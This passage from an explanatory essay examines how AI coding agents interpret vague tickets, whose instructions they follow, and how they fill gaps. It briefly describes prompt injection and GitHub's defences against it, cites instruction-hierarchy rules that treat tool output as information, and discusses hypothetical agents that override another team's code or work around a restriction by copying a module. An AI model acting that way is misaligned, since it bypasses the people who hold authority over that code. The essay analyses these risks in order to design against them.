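|---|---|
| Exports stop after 30 seconds for an account with two million records. | Support worker or server logs |
| The customer needs the full history by Friday for an audit. | Customer |
| An export of that size finishes within 20 minutes, and the customer gets a link by email. | Product manager |
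| Accounts with fewer than 10,000 records still download at once. | Product manager |
| The change doesn't touch the other team's code. | Team lead |

The top two lines are facts that somebody can look up or ask about. The other three are decisions, and most of the effort of writing good acceptance criteria goes into getting the right people to make those decisions. Leaving them open only postpones that work. *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (2026) found that some open-source pull requests stall because nobody has settled a design question or said what would be good enough, rather than because of difficulty with the coding. It recommends that reviewers state their acceptance criteria when they ask for changes. With an agent, that conversation would start after the agent had written the code.

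A checklist can also give a false sense of completeness. The one above doesn't forbid putting another customer's data in the file. A rule like that applies to every ticket, so it makes more sense to write it once in the repository's standing instructions than to rely on each reporter to remember it.

Toppa (2026), in *Trustworthy AI coding*, describes a set of instructions that has Claude Code help write tickets. Claude questions the person who wants the work, fills in a template and adds acceptance criteria as checkboxes. If there are more than six or seven criteria, it suggests splitting the ticket. An agent that hasn't seen the conversation then reads the draft for gaps. Claude corrects plain mistakes itself but asks the person about anything that requires a decision. People therefore still make the decisions in the table, although the agent does most of the writing. This is one developer's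 method, and Toppa gives no measurements.

### Tests written first

A test is an acceptance criterion that a computer can check. In test-driven development, a programmer writes a failing test and then the code that makes it pass. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) counts this method among the earlier attempts to make a programmer's intent visible and easier to check. The method suits agents because they can run the test after every change. For the export ticket, the test could create an account with two million records, start an export and check that a complete file arrives within 20 minutes. If the export needed fifteen minutes, a change that only raised the time limit to ten would fail the test.

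But tests can be poor specifications. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 tasks that had passed the 2024 screening but that one of the company's models kept failing. In 35.5% of them, the tests required specific implementation details and so rejected working solutions. One test required a function named "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the issue. Another 18.8% of the tasks had tests for behavior missing from the description.

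OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken too, some because their tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. It explains that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change rather than to cover every acceptable solution.

An agent that can read the tests in advance will at least use the right function name, but whoever wrote the test has then made part of the design decision, perhaps without meaning to. A test can also check too little. The export test above would pass even if the new query slowed the database for every other customer, which is what went wrong last year.

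Writing tests first also takes a programmer's time. A support worker can't do it, and somebody has to build the two-million-record account. The agent could write the tests itself, but if it has misread the ticket, its tests will repeat the misreading and its code will pass them. A person should check the expected results in those tests, even if nobody reads the rest.

### Specifications drafted by an AI planner

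When nobody has time to write all this down, an AI system can draft it. In spec-driven development, people or agents write a specification before any code, and the coding agent works from that specification. Amazon's Kiro produces separate documents for requirements, design and tasks, and GitHub's Spec Kit follows a similar sequence. Atlassian's Jira Planner, which is for complex projects, reads the code, the team's Jira history and the documents in Confluence, Atlassian's shared wiki. It then defines requirements and writes a technical specification in Confluence.

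Most people find it quicker to correct a draft than to start from an empty page, and a wrong assumption is easier to fix in a paragraph than in a finished pull request. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026), which argues for the practice, cites controlled studies in which specifications cut errors by up to 50%, but calls the evidence "nascent". The 50% figure is the best case and applies to specifications that people had refined.

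Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* that most of the evidence on this approach comes from companies that sell the tools. They interviewed 21 practitioners, read Reddit discussions and examined 266 active repositories. Practitioners reported that agents behaved more reliably with specifications but that planning and review took more work. Many used specifications selectively, mainly for new features. Implementation details seemed to help the agent but went out of date as the code changed. Interviewees mostly described checking the specification against the code when they finished a change, with little checking afterwards.

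Agarwal and colleagues also suggest that individuals may benefit because they have to work out what they want before they delegate. If so, a team that approves a planner's draft without reading it loses much of the benefit.

Students seem to have sometimes treated their specifications this way. In the projects that *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) examined, 14% of the specifications entered the repository in the same commit (saved set of changes) as the code they described, and only 12% changed after coding had started. In one project, 13 of the 17 specifications were eight-word placeholders.

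Atlassian advertises that agents produced "44% more accurate results" with 48% fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The figures come from internal benchmarking that compared agents with and without access to Atlassian's Teamwork Graph, which links a company's tickets, documents, code and people, so they don't measure Jira Planner. On a separate product page, Atlassian calls this "44% better agent output". Atlassian doesn't explain on either page what the tasks were, how it measured accuracy or how many runs it made.

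The more serious risk is that a planner's guess will be mistaken for the organization's decision. Suppose a planner starts from the eight words about exports. It needs a number for "large", so it writes that accounts above 100,000 records will receive their file by email within an hour. That sentence appears alongside rules the company did adopt. The team lead skims and approves the document, the coding agent follows it, and the reviewer finds that the code matches the specification. Nobody has asked the product manager, who would have refused to make anyone wait more than 20 minutes.

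The guess can also affect later tickets. Because Jira Planner draws on a team's past documents, the next planner to work on exports may find the one-hour rule in Confluence and treat it as established policy. A careful reader can see that a ticket is vague and ask about it, but can't tell which sentences came from people once a planner has filled the gaps.

Liu and colleagues faced a small version of this problem when they rebuilt requirements documents from old conversations between people and agents. Some names appeared only in agent-generated code, and the researchers didn't allow those names to become requirements. A team could apply the same rule to its specifications by having the planner give a source for each requirement, such as a ticket, a document or a named person, and mark any requirement without one as an assumption. The product manager would then need to check only the assumptions,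 which in the export specification would include the one-hour rule.

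## Whose instructions is the agent carrying out?

When nobody keeps track of who decided what, a planner's guess can look like company policy. Ordinary tickets have the same problem. The export ticket involves a support worker, a product manager, a team lead, a customer and a second team that owns some of the code. If they want different things, the agent has to put somebody's wishes first. The effective principal is the party whose authority and intentions should govern the task. In law and economics, a principal is anyone on whose behalf someone else acts.

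### Four roles in one ticket

| Role | Who has it for the export ticket | What they can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the words | Support worker | What the customer complained about |
| Authorized the work | Team lead | Whether the team works on it now |
| Benefits from the work | Customer | Whether the resulting file is any use |
| May decide about the code | Each team, for the part it owns | Whether a particular change goes in |

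A developer who files a ticket about her own code and assigns it to an agent is often also the person who will benefit from the work. With one person in all four roles, the agent is unlikely to mistake whose wishes to follow. When tickets cross between departments, different people hold these roles. Trackers record who created a ticket and who assigned it, but often not who will benefit. If the company has a list of who owns which code, it is usually in the repository.

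Even the differences between contributors that the tracker records may not reach the model behind the agent. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of AI assistants that began to involve people other than their main user. It notes that standard chat formats usually put everything people write under a single "user" label, and that training teaches the model to answer that one user. The support worker's description, the product manager's comment and the lead's added guidance can therefore reach the model as one block of text, as if one person had written it all.

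### Six candidates

| Candidate | Best case for following them | Case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | The work is supposed to solve the problem she described | On a public project, she may be a stranger |
| Assigner | He chose to start the agent and can usually direct the team's work | He has no say over the other team's code |
| Owner | She answers for the result, so she has reason to get it right | The tracker named her by default and she has never read the ticket |
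| Code-owning team | It knows what depends on the code and will maintain the change | It can refuse a change but may not care whether exports work |
| Administrator | He set the agent's permissions and standing rules | He set them months before anyone wrote this ticket |
| Organization | Everyone else's authority comes from it | The agent would have to guess what it wants |

The agent's work is for the organization, but "do what the company wants" is far too loose an instruction. An agent following it could reason that the company would not want to lose a large customer, and rewrite another team's code that night. The company already settles such questions by putting different people in charge of different things, and an agent that works out the company's wishes for itself bypasses that arrangement.

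A more workable rule is to treat the assigner as the effective principal, who acts for the organization and only within their own authority. The lead can decide that the team fixes exports this week, but can't decide to change the other team's module or lift a restriction the administrator set. If the ticket names a different owner who has accepted the work, that person can take the assigner's place.

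Under this rule, the reporter's words count because the assigner adopted them. A lead who assigns the export ticket without adding anything presumably wants the support worker's problem solved. So the agent should try to find out what the support worker meant by "large", even though she has no authority to give it orders.

### GitHub's answer

In a November post about the security of its agents, GitHub (2025) asked whether the directive comes from the person who filed an issue or the person who assigned Copilot to it. GitHub says its agents work on behalf of the "initiating user", here the assigner, and must stay within the permissions and context that user grants. Only people with write access to a repository can assign Copilot to its issues.

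GitHub also records who started the work. According to GitHub's *Application card*, the current description of its agents' safeguards, each commit lists Copilot as the author and the person who started the task as the co-author, and the commit message links to the session log. Since December 2025, when someone assigns an issue to Copilot, GitHub also lists that person as an assignee. That person is the nearest thing to an owner unless the team names someone else.

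Choosing the assigner is practical because GitHub can identify that person, check their permissions, and show when they decided to start the agent. If the agent had the same broad permissions no matter who asked, someone with few permissions could use it to do things they couldn't do themselves. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

The rule limits what Copilot may do for the lead, but it doesn't help Copilot much in working out what the lead meant. Copilot could raise the time limit, rewrite the database query or move exports to the background, all within the lead's permissions. It could also change the other team's code if that code is in the same repository, because the lead's write access covers the whole repository. A lead who has spoken to the other team could write what they agreed in the box for additional instructions.

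Write access is also a rough measure of authority. A summer intern on the programming team usually has it, while a product manager often doesn't. GitHub explained in the November post that Copilot reads issue comments only from people with write access. Copilot would therefore read the intern's suggestion to email every file, but not the product manager's comment that small exports must still download immediately.

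This is a reasonable tradeoff for keeping strangers from steering the agent on a public project. In a private company, the people who decide what the product should do often don't write code, so the lead has to copy their decisions into the ticket or the added instructions.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic rank instructions

The model inside the agent has also been trained on whose instructions to follow. Its input arrives in labeled parts. The company that built the application writes one part, usually called the system or developer message. The person using the application writes the user message. Files and pages the model opens come back as tool output.

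OpenAI's Model Spec, last revised on October 29, 2026, is a public description of how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every instruction has an authority level, and that when instructions conflict, the model should follow the "letter and spirit" of the higher one. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then developers' instructions, then users', then weak defaults. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that in the October revision, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged".

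Text from other sources has no authority of its own. Under the first Model Spec, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, models were to treat instructions in quoted passages, attachments and tool output as "information rather than instructions". Versions from 2025 let someone with authority delegate it to such text, for example by asking the model to follow the steps in a file. Since the chain of command has changed little, both rules presumably still apply.

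Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and users. Claude should trust an operator roughly as an employee trusts a manager and a user roughly as it would an adult member of the public, unless the operator gives the user more trust. Which kind of principal a party is depends on its role in the conversation, so an engineer testing her own product can be both operator and user. Documents, search results and tool output aren't principals, so if a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take note of them but not simply carry them out.

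A ticket has much the same status under OpenAI's rules of action as under the constitution, although Mowshowitz contrasts those rules with the constitution's emphasis on character. Under both documents, the ticket's status depends on how it reaches the model.

| How the export ticket reaches the model | Status of "Please fix" |
|---|---|
| The lead types the eight words into the agent's chat | A user's instruction |
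| The lead types "Do the export ticket" and the agent looks it up | Information, with force only because the lead asked for the ticket to be done |
| The tracker inserts the description into the user message | Apparently a user's instruction, although the support worker wrote it |

The lead wants the same thing in all three cases, so a well-designed agent should do the same work in each. An agent that treated a ticket it had looked up only as information might summarize the complaint and stop. Treating everything in the user message as a command would let anyone who can write a ticket description direct the agent.

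A sensible middle course is to treat the assignment as approval of the ticket's main request and the details that support it. Suppose a ticket about exports also asks for new colors on the login page. The lead who assigned it may not have noticed the extra request, so the assignment doesn't clearly cover it. The agent could leave the login page alone and mention the colors in the pull request.

The October Model Spec also limits how far a model should go to infer people's intentions. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, it warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The agent can use the customer's complaint to choose between two repairs, but it shouldn't conclude that the customer really needs a reporting dashboard and build one.

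Both rankings were designed for a product with a developer on one side and a user on the other. They are harder to apply in a company where the lead, the intern and the product manager may all count as users. The other team has no place in either ranking unless somebody gives it one, though under both documents models should consider people affected by their work. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has moved its rule about controlling side effects to a level that users can override. A lead could therefore tell the model to disregard the risk of slowing the shared database, and nothing in the ranking would show that this wasn't the lead's decision to make.

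### What agency law adds

Courts have long had to decide whether a representative was doing what the principal wanted. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of US agency law, distinguishes actual from apparent authority.

A representative has actual authority to do what she reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said and done. This includes steps that are necessary or incidental to the goal. A contractor hired to fix slow exports may rewrite a database query without asking, but replacing the database would be harder to justify as part of the job.

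Apparent authority concerns what other people believe. If a company lets someone act as its buyer, a supplier who reasonably relies on that can hold the company to a purchase, even if the company had privately told the buyer not to make it. The supplier's belief must be traceable to something the company did, because a person can't create authority just by claiming to have it.

Under that condition, "The product manager has approved this" in a ticket is the reporter's claim about an approval. An agent that needs the approval should look for one from the product manager, such as a comment or a changed status. The condition also exposes a risk for the company. A developer on the other team who sees a pull request from the official coding agent may assume that somebody has already cleared it with her manager, and the company encouraged that belief by installing the agent.

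Courts have dealt with vague orders too. In *Ireland v Livingston* (1872), an English merchant ordered 500 tons of sugar from agents in Mauritius, adding that 50 tons more or less didn't matter if it helped them find a suitable ship. They sent about 400 tons and he refused it. The House of Lords decided that he had to accept the sugar because the order was ambiguous and the agents had acted in good faith on a reasonable reading.

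An English appeal court narrowed this in *European Asian Bank v Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983). If an ambiguity is plain from the document itself and there is time, a representative may need to ask for clarification before acting, especially with modern communications. An agent in Linear can post a question within seconds, while a letter from Mauritius took weeks. The word "large" in the export ticket is plainly ambiguous, so the later case is the better guide.

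The analogy has limits. The *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so in law the team lead represents the company and the coding agent is the lead's tool. Apparent authority was developed to protect outsiders who make deals with a company, but the company's own rules mostly determine whether one team may change another's code.

The legal rules and the rules for a coding agent differ most in their purpose. The sugar case decided who bore a loss, and the agents were protected because their reading was reasonable. A coding agent has no money or job to protect, and if its reading of the export ticket is reasonable but wrong, the customer still has no file on Friday. Who answers for that result is a separate question. The law's standard for reading an instruction does carry over. The agent should go by what the person who gave the instruction has said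 and done, and by what a sensible person in the agent's position would take it to mean.

### Who can make a change, and who may

A company can decide that only the other team may approve changes to its code and still leave the repository open to everybody. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure what the people and programs in a system can do, regardless of their titles. It uses "principal" more broadly than we did above, to mean any participant, human or AI, that receives permissions and whose actions can be attributed to it, so the coding agent is also a principal.

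They start with a list of outcomes that matter, such as deleting a file outside the agent's workspace. For each outcome, they look for every minimal sufficient coalition, a group of principals that can bring about the outcome but couldn't if any member dropped out. In their banking example, a case handler with direct access to payments can compensate a client alone. If the handler can only request payments and a reviewer must approve them, the smallest coalition has two members.

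Three measures follow from these groups:

- System Authority is the share of the listed outcomes that anyone in the system can bring about.
- Authority Separation is the average size of the smallest coalition, counting only the achievable outcomes.
- Principal Authority describes one participant. It gets 1 point for an outcome it can achieve alone, 1/2 if it needs one partner, 1/3 if it needs two, and 0 if it can't contribute. Its score is the average over the whole list.

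The researchers applied the measures to 13 configurations of three coding agents, using a list of 599 outcomes. OpenAI's Codex can ask a person for approval, ask a second AI model, or run with "Full Access". Full Access raised the number of achievable outcomes only from 597 to 599, but it reduced the number of participants many of them needed. With approvals on, the agent could achieve 318 outcomes alone and needed a reviewer for 279, so Authority Separation was (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597, or about 1.47. With Full Access, it fell to 1, and the agent's own score rose from (318 + 279/2) / 599, about 0.76, to 1.

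Some settings that sounded restrictive did not reduce what the agent could do alone. OpenCode's "Plan" mode blocks ordinary file editing, but the agent can still edit files by running commands. It could bring about the same 537 outcomes alone in Plan mode as in the normal "Build" mode. Google's Gemini CLI removes the command line in its Plan mode, and the number of achievable outcomes fell from 552 in the default mode to 76 in Plan mode.

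Adding agents doesn't necessarily add a check. Adding a helper agent with the same permissions as the main one creates another participant that can act alone, which the researchers call replication. A reviewer increases separation only if the outcome can't happen without the reviewer.

The same method applies to the export ticket. Suppose the outcome is "Copilot's change to the other team's code reaches the main branch" and the repository requires one approval. According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, the person who asked Copilot for the work can't supply that approval. The smallest coalition is then the lead, Copilot and one other person with the right to approve. But that person could be a colleague who sits next to the lead, and the other team might never hear of the change.

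The company could require the code's owners to approve changes to those files, a setting that GitHub offers. The coalition would still have three members, but one would have to come from the other team. Authority Separation would be the same in both cases, so a company also needs to check that the coalition's members are the people who are supposed to decide.

*AuthorityLens* measures what agents are able to do, so it can't settle who should have the final say on exports. It can show where nothing enforces the company's rules about authority. If an agent finds that it can edit the other team's module, it still doesn't know whether it has permission to do so.

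### Tickets from outsiders

Anyone can open an issue on a public project. A stranger who opens one has no authority over the project but may know more about the bug than anyone who works on it, so the ticket is evidence about a problem. If it says "Exports stop after 30 seconds. Raise the limit to ten minutes," the agent can test the first sentence as a claim and treat the second as a suggestion, since a maintainer would feel free to choose a better fix. A maintainer who reads the ticket and assigns it authorizes work on the problem but doesn't necessarily endorse every sentence.

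The invented company's customer is in a similar position. Her complaint is a good reason to fix exports, and her contract may entitle her to exports that work, which would give her a claim against the company. The company still decides what its engineers do about it.

People can easily tell evidence from instructions because they know who is speaking. A model receives both in the same kind of text, which prompt injection exploits. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents as part of a repository's automated jobs. Its designers assumed that the agent would try to read and change things it shouldn't, so they limited what it could do instead of relying on the model to tell evidence from instructions.

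Some defenses control what reaches the agent. Besides checking for write access, GitHub tries to remove hidden text from issues and comments before Copilot reads them, and shows which files supplied its context. The initiating-user rule depends on this because a lead can't adopt words they can't see. The filter doesn't help much if the lead assigns a long ticket without reading it.

Other limits reduce the harm that a misled agent can do. Copilot can push changes only to a single branch, never directly to the main one. It doesn't get the organization's stored passwords and keys unless someone adds them to its environment, and a firewall restricts where it can send data. In its 2025 post, GitHub said the firewall automatically allows traffic to outside tools connected through MCP, a common standard, to balance security with usability. A company that connects many such tools should therefore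 check what each one can read and send.

Agentic Workflows also separate proposing a change from making it. The agent can read from GitHub but can't write to it directly. Its proposed issues, comments and pull requests go into a holding area. After the agent stops, other programs check whether the workflow's author allowed that kind of change, enforce a limit on the number (three pull requests, for example), and remove secrets and unwanted content. Only changes that pass every check go through. GitHub logs the agent's activity at each boundary so that people can reconstruct what happened.

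None of these checks would catch the ten-minute time limit, because it is one permitted pull request on a permitted branch, with no secrets in it. The defenses are valuable because they work even when the agent is wrong about whose instructions to follow, but they don't help it determine whose intentions the code should serve. GitHub said in March 2026 that it planned further controls based on the role of the person who wrote an issue or comment. These could help a workflow treat a maintainer's ticket differently from a stranger's, though a role such as "maintainer" wouldn't show that someone is in charge of exports.

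### When two principals disagree

Suppose an agent receives two instructions about exports. On Monday, the product manager writes that exports for accounts with fewer than 10,000 records must still download immediately. On Tuesday, the lead adds guidance to send every export by email, because one method is easier to maintain.

According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 Model Spec resolves conflicts between instructions at the same level by favoring explicit instructions over implicit ones, and then later ones over earlier ones. That works well when one person has changed her mind. Here, it would give the lead the final word on how the product behaves just because he wrote on Tuesday, and the product manager could reverse that by repeating her comment on Wednesday.

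Anthropic's constitution comes closer to how companies work. It allows several users to have authority over different matters, such as one over design and another over resources, if the operator tells Claude who decides what. The invented company could state in the agent's standing instructions that the product manager decides what customers see, each team decides about its own code, and the lead decides how his team builds things. The product manager's rule about small exports would then stand, regardless of when the messages were sent, and the lead would still choose the database query and the method for large accounts.

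Sometimes one change can satisfy everyone. Mowshowitz reports that the October Model Spec advises the model to satisfy every reading of an ambiguous request when it can. For example, small files could download immediately and large ones could be emailed, with the same code building both. An agent should look for a solution like this before concluding that two people are in conflict.

A disagreement about permission needs more caution. If the lead says to fix exports by Friday and the other team says that nobody may change its module until Monday, the agent shouldn't weigh one against the other. The lead's deadline applies only to his own part of the work, and urgency doesn't give him control over the other team's code. The new Model Spec, as Mowshowitz describes it, also prohibits models from getting around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. Copying the other team's module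 into the lead's part of the repository and changing the copy would probably violate that rule. The agent can do whatever is possible outside the module and report what remains.

The remaining disagreements are between people who both have authority over the same point. For example, two product managers might share responsibility for exports and want different time limits. Nothing in the ticket can settle that, and an agent that picks whichever limit is easier to code has made a product decision that belongs to the two managers or to whoever they both report to.

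### Tickets that software writes or assigns

Suppose a monitoring program creates a ticket that reads "Export time above 30 seconds for account 118", and an automation rule sends every high-priority bug to Copilot. The reporter and the assigner are both programs with no intentions of their own, so the agent has to consider what the people who set them up wanted. Someone chose 30 seconds as the alarm threshold, perhaps only to know when exports were slow. Someone else wrote the rule to get certain bugs fixed without assigning each one.

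The person who wrote the rule is the better candidate for effective principal, since he authorized the work. But he authorized a kind of ticket and has never seen this one. Agency law offers a useful test, which is what a sensible person in the agent's position would think he wanted. He probably wanted a slow query repaired. If the best response to the alarm is to redesign the export service, the ticket's match with his rule is weak evidence that he wanted that.

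Rules also outlast the conditions they were written for. Say the author wrote the rule in June, when only engineers could mark a bug as high priority. In October, the company adds a support form that lets customers choose the priority. Any customer can now start the coding agent by choosing high priority, although nobody decided to give customers that power. In the terms of *AuthorityLens*, an engineer used to be a necessary member of any coalition that could start the agent this way, and now a customer can take the engineer's place. The rule hasn't changed, so reviewing it alone wouldn't reveal this.

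Administrators can limit such effects across a whole company. Enterprise customers can now control Copilot's cloud agent through centrally managed settings, and at launch an administrator had to turn on the coding agent before enterprise users had access. An administrator could reasonably forbid automatic assignment for code that handles payments. But choosing these settings does not amount to approving each ticket they allow.

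AI systems also write tickets. Copilot can draft an issue and attach relevant code, and GitHub's *Copilot can create issues with code snippets in public preview* (2025) tells people to review and edit the draft before creating the issue. A person who does this adopts the text, much as a lead adopts a support worker's text. If a planning agent creates the ticket and a rule assigns it, no person has adopted that particular wording.

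In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organizations, where it means the range of orders that people carry out without questioning them. For current AI systems, they argue, this covers nearly anything that doesn't break a fixed rule. They warn that when work passes from one agent to a second and then a third, a small misunderstanding can pass along with it because each agent treats what it receives as settled. They want agents to notice when a harmless-looking request is ambiguous enough to challenge or to take to a person.

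Under Anthropic's constitution, when an agent relays an approval it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved the action. Authority can't grow as it moves down the chain. In the earlier example, a planner invented the rule that large files may take an hour. If the planner creates a ticket that reads "Approved: deliver exports within one hour", the coding agent should look for the person who approved that limit. If it finds only the planner's own document, it should still treat the limit as a guess.

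GitHub now shows the reason behind each change that an automation makes to an issue, which helps people see why a ticket reached an agent. For the agent to know whose intentions to follow, an automatically assigned ticket should also name the person currently responsible for the rule that assigned it and state what kind of work the rule covers. When that person leaves the company, someone else should take over the rule or switch it off.

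## How should the agent fill a gap without asking?

An agent that knows it is working for the team lead still has to work out what the lead would want on every point the ticket leaves out. It can look up some of these points, but it has to guess the rest unless somebody tells it.

### Gaps the repository can settle

A gap is recoverable if the agent can find the missing information in the code or in other records it is allowed to read. For the export ticket, the agent can find where the export code is, how the team names new functions, and which other programs use the existing export address. A gap is unrecoverable if only a person can fill it, because it depends on a preference or on a fact nobody wrote down. For example, nothing in the code shows whether the customer would accept a file that arrives twenty minutes later. Of the six categories of implicit requirement in SWE-RPG, code structure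 and naming is mostly recoverable, while business semantics often isn't.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its plan mode instructions for Codex, its coding agent. Under a January 2026 revision, *Improve plan mode prompt*, Codex should search the likely files before asking about a fact, and ask only if it finds several plausible answers or none. It should ask about preferences and tradeoffs early, because it can't find them by searching.

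Whether the agent can recover missing information also depends on what people have recorded and what the agent is allowed to read. If the product manager writes in a linked ticket that nobody should wait more than 20 minutes, the agent can recover that preference by reading the ticket.

An agent can check whether a gap matters by writing down two plausible versions of the missing requirement and looking for a case where their results differ. If nobody would notice the difference, it can follow the style of the surrounding code. Otherwise, it needs a record showing that somebody chose one version. Suppose a new query could sort the exported rows by date or by invoice number. A documented guarantee of date order on a help page is such a record. If the old query just happened to return rows by date, it is still prudent to keep that order because a customer's spreadsheet may depend on it, but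 the agent hasn't learned what anyone wanted.

### What each source is evidence of

| Source | What it is good evidence of | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Linked tickets | What people asked for or decided | A later decision may have replaced it |
| Tests | Behavior that somebody chose to check | The test may preserve an accident |
| Documentation | What the team told users to expect | Nobody may have updated it |
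| Change history | When a line changed, and sometimes why | Many messages say only "fix export" |
| Similar code | How this team usually builds things | The other feature may serve a different need |
| Standing instruction files | Rules for all work in the repository | The author didn't have this ticket in mind |
| Server logs | What happens in use | They don't show what should happen |

A team can settle a recurring gap with the least effort in a file of standing instructions, commonly named *AGENTS.md*. OpenAI advises teams to keep this file concise and update it when Codex makes the same mistake twice. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), a study of agents' pull requests on GitHub, found that much of the revision work came from mismatches with what the team expected rather than from code that didn't function. Teams could have written down many of those expectations in advance. But OpenAI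 also suggests having Codex review its repeated mistakes before the file is updated, so a person should check that the team wants any new rule.

Existing behavior is weaker evidence of intent than it looks. Exports in the invented company stop after 30 seconds. A developer may have chosen that limit to protect the database, or it may be a web server default that nobody considered. The line of code would be the same in both cases, but the change history, a comment or an old ticket might show which is true.

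### When the code and the ticket disagree

A bug report always conflicts with the code in some way, since the reporter wants the program to do something it doesn't do now. A reasonable starting rule is for the agent to follow the ticket on the behavior it asks to change and keep the existing behavior everywhere else. In the OpenRefine task, an agent following this rule would have correctly changed how the program imports tab-separated files and left comma-separated ones alone.

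The same rule helps with a test that fails after the change. If the test checks the behavior that the ticket asks to change, the agent can update the test and say so in the pull request. If it checks anything else, the agent has probably broken something and should fix its own code.

The rule works less well when the code reflects a deliberate decision that the reporter may not know about. Suppose a reporter requests that exports include deleted contacts, but the code filters them out because, according to a comment beside the filter, the company promised to remove them. The ticket is newer, but the reporter may not know about the promise, so the agent can't treat the request as a decision to break it. The agent should leave the filter in place and point out the conflict.

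Sometimes the ticket is wrong about the code. In the earlier rollback example, whoever wrote the ticket blamed Tuesday's release for failures that began on Monday. An agent that checks the logs can look for the real cause, but it should also report the discrepancy, because the person who assigned the ticket may be relying on the same mistake.

### How models read ambiguous requirements

An agent can only do this sorting if its model notices that a requirement has more than one reading. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, tested this with 1,304 short Python tasks. They made four ambiguous versions of each: one with a word that has several meanings, one with unclear grammar, one with a phrase open to several readings, and one with a missing detail. For example, "remove duplicate occurrences" from the list 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 could mean keeping one copy of each number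 (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) or dropping every number that repeats (1, 3, 5).

Six models wrote code from the clear and ambiguous versions, and the researchers ran the same tests on both. Ambiguity lowered the average success rate on the first attempt by 7.2 percentage points. GPT-4 accounts for about half of that drop, and the other five models dropped by an average of about 4 points. The tests accept only the original meaning, so some of these failures come from reasonable readings that differed from it.

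Each model's answers to the same task also conflicted more often when the requirements were ambiguous. Yang and colleagues compared five answers from the same model in pairs, and counted a conflict when the two programs gave different results on at least one test. On one set of tasks, GPT-4's conflict rate rose from 14% with clear requirements to 28% with ambiguous ones, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 7% to 17%. The researchers suggest using such conflicts as a warning sign. An agent could draft several solutions, run them on the same inputs and look more closely at the ticket wherever the results differ. This wouldn't catch a misreading that all the drafts share, and GPT-4's drafts also differed fairly often when the requirements were clear.

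Asking the models directly whether a requirement was ambiguous worked badly. Only about half of the requirements they flagged were ambiguous. The comparison paired each ambiguous requirement with a clear version, so a model could reach 50% by flagging everything, and Claude 3.5 flagged nearly all of them.

These models date from March 2023 to January 2025, and current ones may well do better. The tasks were also single functions with no repository to search, while a real codebase would often show which kind of duplicate removal the team meant. The results are therefore better evidence of how models treat unclear wording than of how often a current agent would get a ticket wrong.

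### Contracts have gaps too

Lawyers and economists have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Nobody can write a complete contract, one that sets out what each party must do in every possible situation. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) give the example of a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

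Such gaps arise partly for the same reasons that tickets are kept short: writing takes time, and some points are better settled later. They also arise because people can't foresee everything and because some terms are hard to describe in a way that anyone could check.

Contracts still work because courts and custom supply many of the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a worker who is paid to carry boxes across a room and finds a vase in the way. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around the vase because she knows other people would blame her for breaking it, and she might have to pay for it or lose her job. A robot that earns a reward only for moving boxes would knock the vase over.

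"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" argues that the gap between what designers reward and what people want is largely unavoidable, so better instructions alone won't close it. An AI system also needs to predict which actions the people around it would consider wrong, and to treat that as a reason against taking them. The paper argues that designers can't solve this by building in a fixed list of values, because norms differ too much from place to place.

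In the export ticket, the speed of the shared database corresponds to the vase, which the instructions don't mention but the agent should still protect. A current model knows from its training that slowing the database down for every other customer is bad. It's less likely to know how close this company's database is to its limit, or that the other team wants notice before anyone changes its code. For coding agents, general norms are probably less of a problem than Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expected in 2018, and local norms are probably more of a problem.

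Another weakness of the comparison is that a court usually fills a gap after a dispute, with both parties there to argue about it, while a coding agent fills gaps as it works, often before anyone else knows they exist.

### Defaults that copy and defaults that push

Courts fill gaps in contracts with default rules, which the parties can usually replace by writing something else. A majoritarian default supplies the term that most parties would have chosen. *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law* (Boardman, 2013) defines a penalty default as one that fills the gap in a way that at least one party won't like, to push the parties into revealing what they want. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced the idea, and scholars have argued ever since about which real rules qualify.

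American sales law has a plausible example of each. A court can supply a reasonable price if a contract leaves it out, but generally won't enforce a contract that leaves out the quantity. The parties can easily write down how much they want, while a court would struggle to work it out afterwards.

A coding agent could use both kinds. It should name a new function the way most of the team would. If the ticket doesn't say how long a customer should wait at most, the agent could fix whatever doesn't depend on that number and leave the rest visibly unfinished, so that anyone who wants the whole job done has to supply it.

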